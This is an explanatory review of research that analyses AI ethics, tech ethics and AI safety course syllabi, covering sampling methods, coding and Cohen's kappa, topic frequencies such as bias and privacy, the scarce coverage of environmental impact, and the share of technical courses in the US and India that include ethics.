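# What studies of AI ethics and AI safety course syllabi have found

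## What is a syllabus study, and where do the syllabi come from?

In a syllabus study, researchers collect syllabi from university courses, sort their contents into categories by stated rules, and count the results. Since 2018, several groups have done this for courses on the ethics of technology and of artificial intelligence (AI), most of them in the United States. They want to know what future engineers, lawyers and designers learn about the harm that computer systems can do, and which subjects the courses leave out. How much their percentages mean depends on the sorting rules and, probably more, on how the researchers obtained the syllabi.

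### The syllabus as evidence

A syllabus sets out a course's aims, schedule, readings and assessment. Syllabi have no standard form, so some researchers first exclude those with too little detail. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), an analysis of 24 syllabi, included only documents that gave the course and institution names, a description or objectives, a grading policy, required resources, expected activities and prerequisites. Much public course material lacks some of these items. Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis*, examined 23 US courses on building software with AI tools and found public learning outcomes (statements of what students should know or be able to do by the end) for only 12.

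Syllabi are convenient to study because they already exist. A researcher can compare courses from dozens of universities on the same points without visiting a classroom or waiting for instructors to answer a survey. Where an instructor has published no syllabus, some studies use the course description in the university's catalogue, which may be only a few sentences long and name no readings.

Omissions from a syllabus are harder to interpret. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) points out that a course may well include ethics even if its syllabus never mentions the subject. The omission shows only that ethics is not an explicit part of the course. A lecturer can spend twenty minutes on biased training data without listing it in the syllabus, and another can schedule "ethics" for the last week and run out of time. Syllabus studies therefore measure what instructors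 announce, not what they teach in class or what students learn.

### Tech ethics, AI ethics and AI safety

The courses in these studies fall under overlapping labels. Tech ethics, the broadest, covers ethical and social questions about digital technology in general, from social media to medical databases, and AI may be only one week of such a course. Green (2021) observes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that in practice the label usually covers applied matters such as codes of conduct and research ethics, with little moral philosophy. AI ethics covers the narrower set of moral and social questions that AI itself raises, such as bias, privacy and accountability. AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI systems that fail, that people misuse, or that escape human control.

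If a company uses software to screen job applicants, a tech ethics course might discuss how much personal data the company should hold on them. An AI ethics course would probably cover whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and who is accountable if it does. An AI safety course would consider a more capable system that can act on the company's computers by itself, and whether its operators could notice and stop it if it began doing something they never intended. The boundaries between these subjects are loose, and instructors freely combine them. For example, Columbia University's computer science department offered a course in 2018 called "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy".

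### From a pile of documents to a percentage

The researchers first define a population, the set of courses they want to describe. Geng and colleagues looked for upper-division, credit-bearing courses at US universities. The course materials had to mention generative AI explicitly, cover at least two stages of software development, and require students to use AI in graded work. Thirty-two courses met the institutional conditions, and 23 met all the conditions. Such rules determine much of the result in advance. Because every course in that sample requires AI use, the study could not measure how common the requirement is.

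Next, the researchers collect the syllabi and extract the parts they want to compare. Garrett and colleagues took topics from wherever they appeared in a document, whether in the weekly schedule, the reading list or the course description. Geng and colleagues ended up with 86 learning outcomes and 211 topic entries.

Raw entries are too varied to count directly. For example, one instructor writes "algorithmic discrimination" and another writes "is your classifier racist?" Two or more researchers therefore usually start with open coding, in which they read a portion of the material and label it as they go, without a fixed list. Garrett and colleagues then used affinity diagramming, in which people write each item on a note, group related notes, and only then name the groups. These groups become the categories of a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for applying them. Under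 a codebook entry for privacy, coders might answer yes if a session title or reading concerns surveillance or the sharing of personal data, and no if it concerns only the technical security of passwords.

The coders then go back through every document with the codebook. They will disagree about some classifications, since a class on facial recognition, for example, could belong under privacy, bias or law. Garrett and colleagues, who give this example, followed what they took to be the instructor's intent. They also left out of their main account any additional category that appeared in fewer than five syllabi, so their published list can omit subjects that some syllabi covered.

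In the last step, researchers count how often each category appears, usually as a share of syllabi. A single syllabus can fall into many categories, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. Because the categories overlap, Garrett and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as a strong signal of a topic's relative importance. Counting syllabi also gives one lecture on privacy the same weight as ten weeks of it.

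A few researchers do part of this work by computer. *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) used a topic model, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together across documents. Human experts still had to name the groups.

### How often do two coders agree?

To test whether a second team would get the same percentages from the same codebook and syllabi, researchers can have two coders work independently and compare their answers. The share of documents on which the coders agree is the obvious measure, but it overstates how consistent they are, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

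Suppose two coders each read 40 syllabi and decide whether privacy is a topic.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

They agree on 18 + 14 = 32 syllabi, so observed agreement is 32/40 = 0.80. Each coder says yes to 22 of 40 (0.55) and no to 18 of 40 (0.45). If the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, both coders would say yes to the same syllabus with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and both would say no with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.505. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

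kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.295 / 0.495 ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement of 80% with a kappa of about 0.6 is therefore only about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare topics. Suppose each coder finds a topic in two of the 40 syllabi, but never in the same ones. They still agree on 36 of 40, or 90%, because both mark the topic absent from those 36. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The raw agreement figure hides the coders' complete failure to agree on which syllabi cover the topic.

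Labelling practice varies a good deal. Geng and colleagues had three people label 93 of their topic entries over three rounds, comparing answers and tightening definitions each time. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two coders, and when it reached 0.80 they divided the remaining 118 entries among the three. For learning outcomes, all three read every entry and discussed it until they agreed, and the paper gives no agreement statistic for that part. One author alone labelled the assessment methods and the AI tools, following rules the group had discussed.

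The two studies that Casey Fiesler's group at the University of Colorado Boulder published in 2020, one on tech ethics courses in general and one on AI courses, also settled disagreements by discussion and reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. This is normal in qualitative research, and discussing a hard case may well produce a better answer than either coder had alone. But without a measure of agreement, readers can't judge how hard the cases were, and researchers can't always calculate one later. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) had two people independently code 36 programmes and resolve their differences by going back to the source. They had not kept their first answers, so they could not calculate how often they had differed.

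### The crowdsourced list

Several of the best-known studies take at least some of their syllabi from one spreadsheet. Its history begins with a *New York Times* op-ed of 14 November 2017, in which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that academics had been "asleep at the wheel" while technology reshaped people's lives. In *CCC Responds to New York Times Article*, Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues (2017) replied for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research. They acknowledged that advances in computing had brought problems, including racial bias, but maintained that society needed computer science more than ever.

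Others objected that university teachers had been working on these questions for years, and Fiesler began collecting evidence. She created a Google spreadsheet that anyone could edit and asked for technology-related ethics courses, or parts of larger courses, from any discipline. On 20 November, six days after the op-ed, Boing Boing's *More than 50 tech ethics courses, with links to syllabi* (2017) reported a total of 57.

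The list held 202 courses in November 2018 and more than 230 in August 2019. Javed and colleagues counted 259 in January 2021, and later that year Green wrote of more than 300. The best recent figure comes from *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026), which refers to an external registry of 335 courses. Fiesler's collection is the only registry the paper names, so 335 is probably the size of the list in mid-2026. If so, the list gained about 145 courses in its first year and only about 76 in the five and a half years after January 2021. Interest in AI grew greatly over that second period, so the slowdown more likely reflects volunteers adding courses less regularly than universities losing interest in the subject. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how much teaching goes on.

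Google marked the original spreadsheet as dangerous, apparently with no means of appeal, and it now contains only a notice linking to a second copy, which anyone can still edit. The second copy has more columns than the early version, including ones for the term, the topics and whether the course is required.

Open editing let the list grow quickly, but it also brought in a wide mix of courses. Early contributors added a biomedical ethics course because its instructor researched medical care robots, and a general AI course at Brown University that had one week on philosophy and another on social and ethical issues. The current copy includes a Bard College course from 2013 and a University of Hong Kong course from 2023, so a sample that isn't filtered by date can span a decade of teaching. For many early entries, the syllabus column held a note such as "not online" or an invitation to email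 the instructor.

Researchers who need full syllabi therefore lose much of the list immediately. Javed and colleagues began with the 259 courses and dropped those whose syllabus was not public, was not in English, or contained no term such as "machine learning" or "data science", which left 123. Since most entries came from the United States and Europe, they searched the web for courses elsewhere and added 43, for a total of 166. A much smaller analysis in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) narrowed a 2018 crowdsourced list to ten undergraduate computer science syllabi that were available in full. Two of the ten devoted a class session to race. Zare and colleagues have so far confirmed 16 relevant courses, some from their own university, and mapped six in depth.

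### Taking every course from a ranking

The other main way of sampling starts from institutions. In a 2019 study, Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues took the top 20 US computer science programmes ranked by *U.S. News & World Report* and gathered all 186 of their courses in AI, machine learning and data science before checking whether each course mentioned ethics.

That order of work is the method's main advantage. Because the sample includes courses without ethics, researchers can calculate what share of technical courses (those whose main aim is to teach technical skills) include any. The crowdsourced list can't provide this figure because people add only courses that deal with ethics. It can show what ethics courses contain, and it includes courses from philosophy departments, law schools and small colleges that a ranking of computer science programmes misses.

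Each method biases the sample in its own way. Garrett and colleagues, who combined AI courses from both sources into a set of 51, think the crowdsourced courses probably over-represent instructors who are active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials. The ranked sample covers only well-known US programmes, and the researchers had only a catalogue description, not a syllabus, for some of its courses. They do not claim that their set is representative.

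Neither route works well for very new subjects, so researchers search the web directly. Geng and colleagues ran structured Google searches in March 2026 because courses on AI-assisted programming were still rare and often appeared on instructors' own websites and the code-sharing site GitHub rather than in stable university catalogues. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* combined keyword searches with appeals online and at a conference on computing for marginalised people. Eighteen of its 24 syllabi were for graduate courses. Such a conference is a likely place to meet instructors who already put justice near the centre of their teaching.

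## Which topics do stand-alone ethics courses cover?

A stand-alone course has ethics as its main subject, unlike a machine learning course that spends one lecture on it. Around 2018, the most common topic in stand-alone courses on technology ethics in general was law and policy. In courses on AI ethics, it was bias, by a wide margin. Both findings come from the two 2020 studies by Casey Fiesler's group, which used partly overlapping sets of syllabi. The group also reported that AI ethics courses covered almost nothing on accessibility or the environment. A 2026 study can be used to check whether the environment is still missing.

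### The 115 tech ethics syllabi

Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, used the crowdsourced list when it held 202 courses. They recorded basic details for all 202, such as the home department and the instructor's highest degree, and coded the topics in 115 syllabi. They let instructors opt out of the study.

Each topic went into only one category. For example, a class on European privacy law could count as law or privacy, but not both. A course with separate classes on law and privacy would count in both categories. The table shows the five most common categories and two of the least common.

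| Topic | Syllabi | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | 66 | 57% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 61 | 53% |
| Philosophy | 61 | 53% |
| Inequality and justice | 59 | 51% |
| AI and algorithms | 55 | 48% |
| Research ethics | 16 | 14% |
| Medical topics | 12 | 10% |

No topic appeared in more than 57% of the syllabi, so tech ethics had no standard curriculum, and two courses could have little content in common. The counts for law and privacy add up to 127, 12 more than the number of syllabi, so at least 12 courses covered both. If the two topics were unrelated, we would expect about 35 courses to cover both, but we can't work out the actual number from the totals alone.

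Of the 115 courses, 10 were specifically about AI and 55 covered AI and algorithms. So at least 45 courses on technology in general gave some time to AI, about four years before the release of ChatGPT.

Of the 100 syllabi that stated learning outcomes, 71 included the ability to critique, 36 the ability to spot ethical issues, and only 10 the ability to apply rules. The low figure for rules is a little surprising because law and policy was the most common topic. Presumably most instructors wanted students to argue about laws and policies more than to practise following them.

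### Who teaches these courses?

Computer science departments ran 67 of the courses. Of the instructors, 40 held their highest degree in philosophy, 36 in information science and only 31 in computer science, so quite a few of the computer science departments' courses probably had a teacher from another field.

Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 318 computing educators in the United States between December 2022 and April 2023 for *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*. Of those who answered a question about who should teach computing ethics, 72% chose a team from several disciplines, 23% chose computing faculty, and fewer than 5% chose only people from outside computing.

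University programmes on AI in health care draw their teachers from a much narrower range of fields. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* found 92 named instructors, of whom 70 came from computational fields and only 3 from the social sciences or humanities. Ethics is just one part of those programmes, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Do instructors report the same topics?

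The survey also offers a check on the topic counts, because Barkhuff and colleagues compared their answers with the 115 syllabi. Privacy came second in both. About 57% of the surveyed ethics teachers said that they cover ethical theories, close to the 53% of syllabi with philosophy. The same four theories were the most common in both studies:

- utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare
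- deontology, which judges them by duties and rules
- virtue ethics, which starts from good character
- social contract theory, which asks what rules people could agree to live under

Far fewer of the 125 instructors who taught ethical theories included the ethics of care (30) or any non-Western view (18).

The survey and the syllabi agree less on theory than they appear to. Most of the surveyed teachers include ethics within a technical course, whereas the 115 syllabi come from stand-alone courses. Among the surveyed teachers of stand-alone courses, 86% said they teach ethical theories. Computing educators may rely on theory more than the wider group of instructors on the crowdsourced list, or many instructors may teach it without listing it in the syllabus.

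Instructors don't seem to consider theory very important, however. When Barkhuff and colleagues asked ethics teachers to rank six learning outcomes, awareness of computing's good and bad effects on society came first on average and knowledge of ethical theories came last. The researchers suspect that some instructors teach the theories because the textbook includes them, or because they feel unable to change the curriculum.

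Law was the most common topic in the syllabi but only 11th of 23 in the survey. Barkhuff and colleagues think the type of course explains the difference, since teachers of stand-alone courses in their survey covered law more often than the others did. The samples also differ, because the crowdsourced list includes law school courses and the survey went only to people who teach computing.

The gap is even larger for research ethics, which 59% of the surveyed teachers said they cover but 14% of the syllabi include. The type of course can't explain this gap, because teachers of stand-alone courses and other teachers gave similar answers. Barkhuff and colleagues suggest that instructors teach research ethics without listing it on the syllabus.

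The sorting rules may also have contributed. The most common research ethics topic in the survey was data management, and a coder who had to choose one category could easily have put a class on it under privacy. Surveys also tend to overstate what courses cover, whereas syllabi tend to understate it. Survey respondents can tick a subject they mentioned only briefly, and the recruitment email probably attracted teachers who already cared about ethics.

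### The 31 AI ethics courses

For their study of AI courses, Garrett and colleagues found 31 stand-alone ethics courses at 22 US universities. Some came from the same collection as the 115 tech ethics syllabi, so the two sets of results are not independent. The topics of the 31 courses fell into eight main categories.

| Category | Share of 31 syllabi | Examples of content |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | discrimination, fairness, gender bias |
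| Automation and robots | 71% | jobs, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, robot rights |
| Law and policy | 55% | who should regulate AI, predictive policing, European data protection law |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% | human responsibility, human dignity, how to build morals into AI systems |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | recommender systems, targeted advertising, effects on democracy |
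| Privacy | 32% | workplace surveillance, unexpected sharing of personal profiles |
| Future of AI | 26% | future technologies, the future of human jobs |
| History of AI | 19% | history of computing, ideas about intelligence |

With only 31 syllabi, each course is worth about three percentage points. The gap between law and philosophy, for example, is three courses.

Garrett and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as a measure of importance. Privacy, for example, appears in 53% of the tech ethics syllabi and 32% of the AI ethics ones, but the 32% includes only courses where privacy was an explicit topic. The researchers also found privacy in classes on bias, regulation and automation, so the share of AI ethics courses that discussed it was higher by some unknown amount.

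The ranking also depends on how broad the researchers made each category. They counted bias separately from "consequences of algorithms", although it is one of those consequences. If they had combined the two, the category would have covered at least 87% of the courses and ranked first. "Automation and robots" combines lost jobs, autonomous weapons and robot rights, and would probably rank lower if they split it up. They kept separate categories for the future and history of AI partly because so many instructors used the words "future" and "history" in their schedules, often without further detail.

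The philosophy category contains little moral theory. Only two of the 31 syllabi mentioned traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism or deontology. The other courses in the category dealt with subjects such as human responsibility, the meaning of life, and the possibility that AI threatens human existence. Two in 31 is about 6%, while 86% of the stand-alone teachers in the later survey said they teach ethical theories. The survey covered computing ethics in general, so the two groups are not directly comparable. But the gap is so wide that I would guess many AI ethics teachers also introduce the theories without naming them in the syllabus.

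Bias was also the most common applied topic in the survey, at 70%, ahead of privacy at 64% and diversity, equity and inclusion at 57%.

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* found that 10 of 18 graduate courses focused on fairness, 8 on ethics, 5 on transparency and 4 on accountability. The researchers had a language model search their 24 syllabi for themes, and checked its counts by hand after it reported more syllabi than they had given it. The results add little further support, because two of the researchers' three main search phrases for finding syllabi contained the word "fairness", which favored courses on that topic.

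They define justice as giving people what they need to remove the barriers they face, and it was one of the least common themes even in this sample. A course can spend weeks on statistical definitions of fair treatment without discussing those barriers. The broader category of inequality and justice that Fiesler and colleagues found in 51% of syllabi would probably include both that kind of course and courses that cover justice in this sense.

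### Is the environment still missing?

Garrett and colleagues also looked for gaps by comparing all 51 of their courses, including the technical ones, with a published classification of the subjects in AI ethics guidelines. Only one course mentioned accessibility, which concerns whether people with disabilities can use a technology. Gender bias was a common topic, but no syllabus specifically mentioned the lack of diversity in the AI workforce. The researchers also said sustainability was missing from their data, although earlier in the paper they had listed it as a topic in one technical course. Apparently none of the 31 stand-alone courses included it.

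Some general tech ethics courses did cover the environment at that time. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, notes that the 115 syllabi included work on green computing and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. She thinks the AI ethics courses in the 2020 study lacked such material because they predated the boom in generative AI. In North America, data centres' power demand rose from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 a year later. If Hooper is right, newer syllabi should cover the environment more.

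In the summer of 2025, Hooper searched Google for "AI ethics course", "AI ethics syllabus" and "AI ethics curriculum", and went through the first ten pages of results for each. She kept syllabi from accredited universities that dated from 2023 to 2025 and excluded open online courses and professional training. This left 24 syllabi: nine from 2023, nine from 2024 and six from 2025. Fourteen came from departments outside science and engineering, and 22 from universities in the top US category for research activity. The paper is inconsistent about some other details, such as the number of undergraduate courses, which is 16 in the text but 18 in the list of syllabi.

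Hooper took topics first from the schedules and then from the learning outcomes and course descriptions, counting each topic once per syllabus. She sorted them into four categories that Tuovinen and Rohunen proposed in 2021, then marked those that concerned AI's social or environmental effects. A topic's category could depend on its wording. A class on "fairness" would count as practical guidance, because the codebook puts positive principles there, while one on "algorithmic discrimination" would count as a present-day problem.

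She did the main coding alone. A second scholar reviewed her decisions and agreed with at least 70% of them. That figure is modest, especially since the reviewer was checking existing codes rather than coding independently. It is also not corrected for chance.

| Category | Topics coded | Social | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless foundations (basic concepts and ethical theories) | 56 | 8 | 0 |
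| Practical guidance (principles and guidelines) | 93 | 70 | 1 |
| Here and now (current uses of AI and their problems) | 127 | 112 | 8 |
| Beyond the horizon (possible future AI) | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 285 | 194 | 9 |

The environment is no longer completely missing, but it accounts for only 9 of 285 topics, about 3%. Most of the nine came up within broader discussions of AI's effects on society. In the conference abstract, Hooper describes an "emerging awareness" of AI's connection with communities and ecosystems. In the paper itself, Hooper calls environmental coverage marginal, which fits the numbers better.

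These figures count topics, not courses, so they don't show how many of the 24 syllabi mention the environment. The number is at most nine and could be much smaller, since one course with separate classes on energy, water and carbon emissions would account for three of the nine topics. Coverage has probably increased since Garrett and colleagues found no stand-alone course on the subject, but it's hard to say by how much, because the two studies found their syllabi in different ways and counted different things.

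The gap between 194 social topics and 9 environmental ones is also partly due to how the codebook defines the two categories. Hooper counts privacy, security, transparency, bias, labour, health and the economy all as social, which covers most of what people usually mean by AI ethics. The environmental category is much narrower, covering subjects such as energy, climate and water use. Comparing it with a single social subject of similar breadth, such as privacy, would be fairer, but Hooper gives no separate counts for these subjects.

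Even so, 3% is low, and the study of health AI programmes also suggests that sustainability is rarely taught. Its researchers found ethics in the advertised curricula of 29 of the 36 programmes and sustainability in none, although they would have counted any mention of AI's environmental impact, energy use or computing demands. Finding none in a sample of 36 is still compatible with a true share of up to about 10%. The programmes' public materials are also less detailed than a full syllabus, and the researchers counted any topic those materials didn't mention as not covered.

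Hooper ends with a checklist for instructors who want to cover the missing topics. It includes AI's energy use and carbon emissions, the water that data centres use, the extraction of raw materials for hardware, and the use of AI to deal with climate change. Some of these would fit easily into existing classes. A session on the people AI harms, for instance, could include those who live near a data centre as well as those an algorithm treats unfairly.

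Accessibility is harder to check, because none of the newer studies measures it as a topic. Hooper has no separate code for it. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* scores the accessibility of a course's own resources. In the survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 52% of ethics teachers said they cover "access to technology", which could equally mean affordable internet connections or software that works for blind users. The most direct evidence among these studies still comes from Garrett and colleagues, who found accessibility in one of 51 courses, using syllabi from 2019 or earlier.

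## How many technical computing courses include ethics?

Most technical courses on AI and machine learning don't mention ethics in their published materials. A 2019 study of leading US computer science programmes found ethics in 12% of these courses. Later studies found that courses that include it usually spend one or two sessions on it. Ethics is more common as a separate degree requirement. In a 2025 sample of US universities, 40% of computer science degrees required an ethics course.

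Some educators want ethics taught inside technical courses because students can skip an ethics elective. Fiesler argues in *AI Ethics for All*, a set of slides for a talk, that integrated teaching reaches everyone who takes the class and presents ethics as part of technical work. She also lists advantages of separate courses, such as expert teachers and time for theory. Dougherty (2026) credits Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, with popularising a version of integrated teaching in which philosophers and computer scientists design short lessons together.

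Some people have opposed including ethics in technical computing courses for decades. Fiesler quotes a 1997 letter to *Communications of the ACM* objecting that discussing the social impact of computing is not computer science, just as debating the morality of nuclear weapons is not physics.

### The top 20 US programmes

*Integrating Ethics within Machine Learning Courses* (Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues, 2019) found that 12% of technical courses in AI, machine learning and data science mentioned a topic related to ethics, such as privacy, fairness or bias. Among all 186 courses collected, including those whose main subject is ethics, the share was 19% (36 courses).

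The published figures imply that about 170 of the 186 courses were technical and about 20 of those mentioned ethics. The other 16 or so of the 36 would then be ethics courses. This fits the later study by Garrett and colleagues, which examined 20 technical courses that included some ethics.

Saltz and colleagues "erred on the side of inclusivity" when deciding which courses included ethics, according to their methods as quoted by Garrett and colleagues. A machine learning course could qualify by listing privacy as a topic, even if the lecture was purely mathematical. But Saltz and colleagues had only a catalogue description for some courses, so they would have missed some of the ethics teaching.

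The 20 technical courses came from 12 universities, and most of their syllabi named topics without explaining them. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics. Most classes that covered them aimed to avoid bias, promote fairness and protect privacy, which Garrett and colleagues think may mean that instructors treated them as mathematical problems. Three courses covered differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Students can learn to do this well without discussing whether anyone should have collected the data.

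Some syllabi listed the topic only as "ethics", which could mean anything from moral theory to professional conduct. Harassment and the ethics of data collection each appeared in one course.

These 20 courses varied less in when they covered ethics than in what they covered. Most left it until the last two classes, though one mentioned it on the first day. Another gave it no date and listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows", the phrase Garrett and colleagues used in their title. Some of the courses may therefore have run out of time and taught less ethics than they announced.

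Garrett and colleagues suggest saving time by changing the assignments instead of adding lectures. Some of the technical courses already had students practise their skills on social problems. Similarly, Saltz and colleagues had students answer a list of ethics questions about their own machine learning projects. In a pilot with 85 students, they found that the list helped students identify ethical problems in their projects.

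### How much does a course description miss?

Lyford and Mei (2022), in *Where Is Data Ethics in Postsecondary Data Science Courses?*, give a rough idea of how much researchers miss when they have only a catalogue entry. They collected descriptions of 361 data science courses at 81 US institutions and found detailed syllabi for 98 of them. Both researchers coded every document independently, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa was 0.94 for descriptions and 0.87 for syllabi).

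Ethics appeared in 26% of the descriptions and 41% of the syllabi. For the 98 courses with both documents, we can compare the two directly:

| | Ethics in syllabus | No ethics in syllabus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics in description | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| No ethics in description | 21 | 52 | 73 |
| Total | 40 | 58 | 98 |

Ethics appeared in the descriptions of 25 of these courses and in the syllabi of 40. Both counts cover the same courses, so the gap can't come from a difference in samples. Of the 40 courses with ethics in the syllabus, 21 had no sign of it in the description.

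Conversely, six courses mentioned ethics in their catalogue descriptions but not in their latest syllabuses. Some of those six may once have matched their descriptions, because different instructors often teach the same course and a catalogue entry can stay unchanged for years.

Lyford and Mei's 41% is much higher than the 12% from Saltz and colleagues, but the two studies used very different definitions. Lyford and Mei also counted an emphasis on critical thinking, and some courses in their sample were mainly about data ethics. The sample included liberal arts colleges as well as large research universities.

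Of the 40 courses with ethics in the syllabus, 16 returned to it throughout the term, 9 gave it one unit, 10 gave it one day, and 5 were unclear. Lyford and Mei conclude that 60% of the courses confined ethics to a single unit or day, but that figure includes the five unclear cases. Without those cases, the figure is 19 of 40, or 48%. Twelve of those 19 courses covered ethics in the last week, similar to the technical AI courses that Garrett and colleagues examined.

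### The 955 US syllabi

*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) has the largest US count. It analysed 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities and found AI ethics in 83, or 8.7%. Most of the 83 were broader technical courses, and most gave ethics one or two sessions. Common themes were algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

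This 8.7% is more comparable to the earlier 19% (36 of 186) than to the 12%, because the 83 courses include some devoted to AI ethics and the 12% leaves such courses out. But a drop in ethics teaching from 19% to 8.7% is hard to believe after several years of growing public concern about AI. More likely, the two teams used different definitions of an AI-related course and of ethics content.

The same two researchers also worked on Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani (2026), in *Who Teaches AI Ethics?*, which uses different data. It is a survey of 91 computing instructors across the United States, so it provides no second count of syllabi. The instructors were strongly inclined to include AI ethics in their teaching but reported persistent barriers. In her slides, Fiesler lists barriers from another survey of computing educators:

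- too much other material to cover
- too little control over the curriculum
- uncertainty about how ethics relates to the course
- doubts about their own expertise

The share of courses that include ethics is much higher in surveys than in syllabi. *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey with nearly 140 responses, in which almost two-thirds of instructors said the computing course they had taught most often in recent years included ethics. The recruitment message contained the word "ethics", so instructors with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to reply.

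### The 3,395 Indian syllabi

*AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) found substantive AI ethics content in only 75 of 3,395 courses, or 2.2%. The study started from the top 100 engineering institutions in India's national ranking and collected syllabi as they stood in June 2025. It used AI degrees where institutions offered them, and otherwise computer science and related programmes such as information technology.

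Where a course's title and description didn't mention AI ethics, the researchers searched its learning outcomes for related themes such as fairness, privacy, safety and effects on society. Two people reviewed the documents and checked each other's work, but the paper gives no measure of how often they agreed.

"Substantive" turned out to be a low bar in practice:

| Time given to AI ethics | Share of the 75 courses |
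|---|---|
| One session | 60% |
| Two sessions | 20% |
| One week (three to five sessions) | 13% |
| Whole course | 7% |

The last row is about five courses, with titles such as "Artificial Intelligence Ethics" and "Responsible AI in Societal Deployment". The other 70 or so were technical courses in subjects such as machine learning, robotics and natural language processing, and they made up about 2% of all the technical courses in the sample.

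Mittal and colleagues sorted the content of the 75 courses into eight themes.

| Theme | Share of the 75 courses |
|---|---|
| Privacy, law and the handling of data | 42% |
| Accountability and policy | 32% |
| Moral reasoning and ethical frameworks | 24% |
| How people and AI systems work together | 24% |
| Bias and fairness | 18% |
| AI safety and robustness | 16% |
| Problems specific to generative AI | 11% |
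| Justice and effects on society | 8% |

The shares add up to 175%, so the average course covered fewer than two of the eight themes, which is about what one would expect when most courses have a single session.

Bias appeared in only 18% of the Indian courses, compared with 87% of the stand-alone US courses on AI ethics. It was also among the most common topics in the technical US courses. Bias ranks below privacy in the Indian courses partly because the privacy category also includes law and regulation, but 18% is still surprisingly low for a topic that fits easily into a machine learning lecture. Mittal and colleagues suggest that Indian courses could use local examples, such as algorithmic bias linked to caste and religion, or the ethics of Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

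The learning outcomes range from proposing ways to reduce privacy risks to comparing regulatory strategies. Two of the eight types the paper lists, "Policy for AI ethics" and "Global governance on AI", are topics rather than things students should be able to do.

None of the 75 syllabi documented an assessment specifically on AI ethics. They listed quizzes, projects and exams without giving the content. Some of the 75 are whole courses on AI ethics, and any exam in those would presumably test the subject, so the finding is more informative about the technical courses. If a course has one session on ethics and no stated assessment of it, students have little reason to think it will affect their grade.

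Over 90% of the syllabi also listed no reading specifically on AI ethics.

Fewer than half of the 100 institutions had curricula or detailed syllabi on their websites, and the 75 courses came from 22 universities. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative, and they think it probably favours instructors who are comfortable sharing their materials.

### Why 12%, 8.7% and 2.2% are not a ranking

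The headline figures published in 2019 (12%), 2025 (2.2%) and 2026 (8.7%) aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different denominators. The figures therefore don't establish a trend over time, or that US universities teach AI ethics four times as often as Indian ones.

| Study | Courses in the count | With ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltz and colleagues, technical courses | about 170 in AI, machine learning and data science | about 20 | 12% |
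| Saltz and colleagues, all courses | 186 in the same subjects | 36 | 19% |
| Lyford and Mei, descriptions | about 360 in data science | 92 | 26% |
| Lyford and Mei, syllabi | 98 in data science | 40 | 41% |
| Aljedaani and Parthasarathy | 955 related to AI | 83 | 8.7% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 3,395 in computing generally | 75 | 2.2% |

The biggest problem with comparing the Indian and US figures is that their denominators differ. A computing degree includes many courses, such as databases or computer networks, where nobody would expect a class on AI ethics. The US studies left most of those out. Mittal and colleagues don't say how many of their 3,395 courses were about AI. If a quarter were, and those included all 75 courses with ethics, the Indian share would be 75 out of about 849, or 8.8%, almost exactly the US figure. If only a tenth were, it would be 22%.

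Some technical subjects have hardly any ethics teaching. Between 2017 and 2023, Embedded EthiCS put ethics lessons into Harvard undergraduate courses from every major area of computer science except the theory of computing, the study of which problems computers can solve and how much time they need. Dougherty found no published ethics lesson built around one of the theory's central results, though he didn't search exhaustively. He thinks the subject has more to offer than its teachers assume. For example, Rice's theorem proves that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what an arbitrary program does, so students could use it to examine a company's claim that its software checks are complete. Until such lessons exist, each theory course in a sample will lower the percentage of courses found to include ethics.

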